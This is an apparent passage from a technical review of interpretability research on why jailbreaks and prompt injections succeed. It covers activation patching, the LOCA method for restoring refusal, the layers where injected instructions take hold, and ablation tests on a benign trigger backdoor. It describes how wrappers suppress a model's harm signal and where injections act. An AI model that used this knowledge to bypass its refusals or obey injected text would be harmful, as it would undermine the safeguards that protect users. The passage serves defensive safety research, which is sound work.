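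Template tokens that can't attend to the suffix receive little more than the bare request, so it isn't surprising that these attacks failed. The comparison between paths is more informative, because the attacks failed after the knockout even though the model could still attend to the suffix directly while writing its response.

The path does more than make the response begin with agreement. When Ben-Tov and colleagues started the response with an agreeing phrase themselves and repeated the knockout, it still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

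To test sufficiency, they used 300 pairs of attacks with the same request, one successful and one failed. At every layer, they copied what attention added to the template tokens in the successful run into the failed run. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. This shows that the information gathered at the template is usually enough, but that information comes from the whole prompt, including the request, so the result doesn't show that the suffix's contribution alone is enough. Both experiments also treat the suffix as a unit, so they can't justify highlighting particular tokens within it.

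### LOCA

The search by Kumar and Ahuja for internal changes that restore refusal aims for a much smaller set. Their method, LOCA, explains one jailbreak at a time and works on one layer at a time:

1. It matches the tokens of the jailbreak with those of the plain request. The template tokens are the same in both prompts, so they match one to one. The messages usually differ in length, so LOCA repeats or skips tokens of the plain request until the lengths agree. With a 10-token request and a 200-token jailbreak, each request token would match 20 jailbreak tokens.
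2. It ranks the possible changes. Each change moves one token's hidden state along one direction, towards the matching state from the plain request. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to describe hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers interpret a direction by looking at texts that activate it strongly.
3. It makes the highest-ranked change and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone.
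4. It ranks the changes again, because the first change may have altered the value of the others, and continues until refusal returns or it has made 20 changes.

The dictionary for Llama has more than 100,000 directions, so a 200-token prompt allows over 20 million changes, too many to test individually. LOCA estimates the effect of each one with a gradient:

$$d(i, v) = \left[\nabla_{h_i} \text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p) \cdot v\right] \times \left[(h'_i - h_i) \cdot v\right]$$

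The KL divergence measures how far the jailbreak's probabilities for the first response token, p, are from those of the plain request, p₀. The first bracket is the rate at which this gap changes as the hidden state hᵢ moves along direction v. The second is the distance hᵢ would move along v to match h′ᵢ, the state from the plain request. If the rate is 2 and the distance is −0.3, the predicted effect on the gap is −0.6. LOCA picks the change with the most negative predicted effect. Across 28,000 changes on Llama, predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.81, with the largest errors in the earliest layer tested.

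On Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA restored refusal with an average of about six changes. Two earlier methods generally failed even after 20. The other models needed more changes, and refusal usually returned only when LOCA worked on later layers:

| Model | Layer at which refusal generally returned | Average changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 6–8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 36 | 9 |

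The earlier methods average their gradients over all tokens and choose every change at the start. LOCA did worse when Kumar and Ahuja removed its token-by-token scores and repeated ranking, so these two features explain much of its advantage. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the earlier methods, because they were designed to find directions that affect refusal in general, and Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them to explain single jailbreaks.

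The count of six depends on the first response token, which is only a proxy for refusal. LOCA also did better in a check of Llama's full responses, but that check came after all 20 changes, so it doesn't confirm that six are enough. The search also isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible set, since a later change can make an earlier one unnecessary. Undoing the changes one at a time would show whether any had become unnecessary.

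In one example, a wrapper told Llama to operate in a special mode, and LOCA restored refusal with two changes at layer 11. The first, at a template token, strengthened a direction associated with harmful requests. The second, at a punctuation mark in the message, weakened a direction associated with requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the wrapper had suppressed a signal of harm and made the request resemble a harmless coding task. At layer 3, restoring refusal for the same jailbreak took five changes. The last one strengthened a direction associated with harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misinterpreted this direction, but a change can have a causal effect even when its label is wrong.

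### Why a position is not a span

The tokens whose hidden states LOCA changed are a poor basis for a highlight. In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly selected tokens from the user's message, which includes the wrapper as well as the request. By the middle layers, it had shifted towards template tokens and almost always selected punctuation. These two trends overlap because Kumar and Ahuja count every template token as punctuation. A highlight based on the middle layers would mark full stops and formatting tokens that the user didn't write.

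A token's hidden state carries information from earlier tokens, so changing the hidden state at a full stop may prevent the failure even if replacing the full stop in the text has no effect.

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used pairs of questions that differ only in a key word, such as one about making a bomb and one about making a cake. They copied hidden states from the harmful question into the harmless one and checked whether Qwen2.5-3B refused. Copying from tokens before the key word had no effect, because their hidden states were identical in both runs. Copying at the key word caused refusals from the early layers onwards. Copying at the next token, such as the question mark, had almost no effect in the early layers but a very strong one in the middle layers.

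The question mark was the same in both prompts, so it can't have caused the difference in the output. It had received information from the key word. Across 40 pairs, the effect moved to later tokens in deeper layers. A tool that highlighted the position with the largest effect would often mark the wrong word, even though the patching result was correct.

LOCA worked about as well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the jailbreak's tokens to the plain request's tokens at random. They suggest that most tokens in the plain request carry similar information about safety, so a hidden state from almost any of them would work. A successful change therefore doesn't mean that one word in the jailbreak should have been a particular word from the plain request.

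To link an important position to a span, the experimenter has to edit the text. If replacing the span changes both the hidden state at that position and the failure rate, and restoring the original state brings the failures back, this is evidence that the span causes failures and that its effect passes through that state. Without the edit, finding the position supports only the claim that failures depend on the hidden state there.

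### Where a prompt injection takes effect

A model's layers can contain information about an attack well before the first layer where a change has any effect. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of a customer service agent and then sent messages telling them to abandon it. For each successful attack, they replaced the hidden state of the prompt's last token, one layer at a time, with its average over runs in which the model had resisted. They then recorded how often the model resisted.

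In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, a probe could distinguish injections from ordinary messages with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, but patching had little effect before layer 19. Patching worked best at layer 24, where it reversed about 90% of the successful attacks. Its effect also rose late in other models.

This seems to conflict with LOCA, which restored refusal by changing Llama's early layers, but the two experiments changed different tokens. Wen and colleagues changed only the last token, so if they overwrote it in an early layer, later layers could still copy the attack's influence into it from the tokens before it. LOCA could change those earlier tokens. The injection result is therefore evidence about when the last token becomes important, and earlier layers may still matter at other positions.

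Most of the signal at layer 24 had arrived from earlier layers. Replacing the whole hidden state there reversed 90.5% of the attacks, while replacing only what attention added at that layer reversed 21%, as did replacing only what the MLP added. The decision to obey is therefore not necessarily made at layer 24. Wen and colleagues describe the layer as a leverage point, a good place to intervene in a decision that builds up over many layers.

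Controls matter as much here as in text edits. For two public collections of attacks, the researchers compared the average from resisting runs with a random change of the same size. The table gives the share of successful attacks that each change reversed:

| Attacks | Layer 24: resisting average | Layer 24: random | Layer 36: resisting average | Layer 36: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
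| Gandalf | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

At the last layer, any large disturbance worked equally well, so without the random changes for comparison, that layer would have looked almost as important as layer 24. A change after the last layer can directly alter only the first token of the response, so these reversals probably also reflect how strongly a response depends on its opening.

The size of the effect varied considerably between attacks. On two other public collections with more diverse wording, patching at layer 24 reversed only 12% of successful attacks, compared with 1% for a random change. In tests with agents, patching one token did no better than random noise. Wen and colleagues suggest that an agent's decision develops over several generated steps, so no single token controls it. Finding no effect from patching one token in an agent's run would not show that the injected instruction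 was harmless.

### Attribution must be checked by ablation

Attribution methods score internal features, such as the directions in a sparse autoencoder, by their estimated contribution to an output. Ablation removes a feature to measure how the output changes. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on models with a harmless backdoor, in which a fixed phrase makes the model continue an English text in French or German. Because the researchers knew the trigger and could measure the output's language automatically, they could check whether features associated with the trigger controlled the behaviour.

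They looked for features that were active on prompts with the trigger and inactive on ordinary text and translation requests. They then tested these features in two ways. Removing them from prompts with the trigger tested whether they were necessary, and adding one to prompts without the trigger tested whether it was sufficient. The table gives results for the French trigger at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, from autoencoders of one design that the researchers trained on text with extra examples of the trigger. Each score comes from whichever of these autoencoders did best on it:

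| Location of the features | F1 score for detecting the trigger | French rate after adding a feature | Drop in French rate after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Whole hidden state | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

All three locations had features that detected the trigger perfectly, but only features of the whole hidden state controlled the language. For German, removing such features in the same group of autoencoders lowered the rate of German output by 0.92, but adding one never produced German, so they were necessary for the backdoor but not individually sufficient. However, an autoencoder trained on text without the trigger had a feature at the same layer that produced German 93% of the time, so a sufficient feature can exist even if one autoencoder doesn't reveal it.

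Attribution could not replace these tests. Antoun and colleagues scored each feature by multiplying its activity, h, by a gradient:

$$A_j = h_j \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_j}$$

M is the model's score for a set of French tokens minus its score for a set of English ones. The product estimates how much M would fall without feature j. At layer 31, three features associated with the trigger ranked among the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. But when the researchers removed all three, the share of French responses rose from 0.71 to 0.77. With 100 prompts, the increase could easily be chance, though the result is strong evidence against a large drop. Adding the features to other prompts produced French at most 3% of the time.

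Antoun and colleagues conclude that these late features reflect a choice of language the model has already made. The features have high attribution scores because they help produce the next French word, but removing them comes too late to change the language. A safety tool could likewise wrongly identify features that are active whenever a model is about to comply as the cause of its compliance. The gradient scores that Token Highlighter gives to input tokens also need to be checked by removing the high-scoring tokens and seeing whether the model still complies.

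To ablate a feature, the researchers first replaced the hidden state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of it. In two of the four autoencoders behind the table's last row, this step alone eliminated the French responses. They therefore measured each drop from the reconstructed run instead of the original run, so that they would not attribute the autoencoder's damage to the removed features. They also excluded cases in which the reconstruction had already suppressed the backdoor.

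### Unnatural hidden states

Patching leaves the text intact, but it can create hidden states that no text would produce. Suppose the natural states are all the points within a distance of 1 from the origin. Replacing the second coordinate of the natural state (0.9, 0) with that of another, (0, 0.9), gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the origin. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a simple model like this one, enough such patches are certain to produce unnatural states. LOCA also mixes two states, since it changes one direction and keeps the rest.

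An unnatural state is a problem if it makes the model produce the expected answer in a way it never normally would. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a test for this by planting extra pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts but could become active when a patch disturbed the model. Switching the pathways off showed exactly which successful patches had depended on them.

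Checking whether a patched state looked natural did not identify these false successes. On a pronoun-choice task, two common measures of distance from natural states did worse than chance. A better test was to limit neurons later in the model to their normal ranges and check whether the patch still produced the same answer. This worked well when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but was often unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

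Patches chosen by an optimisation procedure were especially vulnerable to artificial shortcuts. When Liu and Chen trained one such method on models whose planted pathways visibly affected individual neurons, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task went mainly through those pathways. LOCA also searches for changes with a large effect on the output, so it may share this weakness. Ben-Tov and colleagues copied a fixed set of values, so their experiment had less opportunity to find an artificial shortcut.

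The danger may be rarer in models without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on individual neurons outside their normal ranges, but in Qwen2.5-7B about 30% did in one restricted search on a grammar task. None of these tasks involved refusals, so the figures can't be applied directly to jailbreaks. They are still a good reason to repeat an important patching result with a different source prompt and to confirm it with a text edit. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measure and of the altered prompt can also change the conclusions.

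### Backup paths

Removing an important component may have little effect because another part of the model takes over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another often compensated by contributing more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation by comparing a component's direct contribution with the change after its removal. If a component contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct token, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up for about 0.3.

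Compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups recover about 70% of the lost effect, which would leave 30% visible. But in a safety test, that 30% might be too small to turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse, so the failure rate could stay the same even though the component had been mainly responsible for the behavior.

As with spans C and D, the experimenter can look for a backup by disabling the suspected components together. The experimenter can also copy a component's values into a run that lacks them, because a component can be enough to change the output even when a backup makes it unnecessary. In Antoun and colleagues' experiments, the late French features failed both when they were removed and when they were added. A backup could explain only the removal result.
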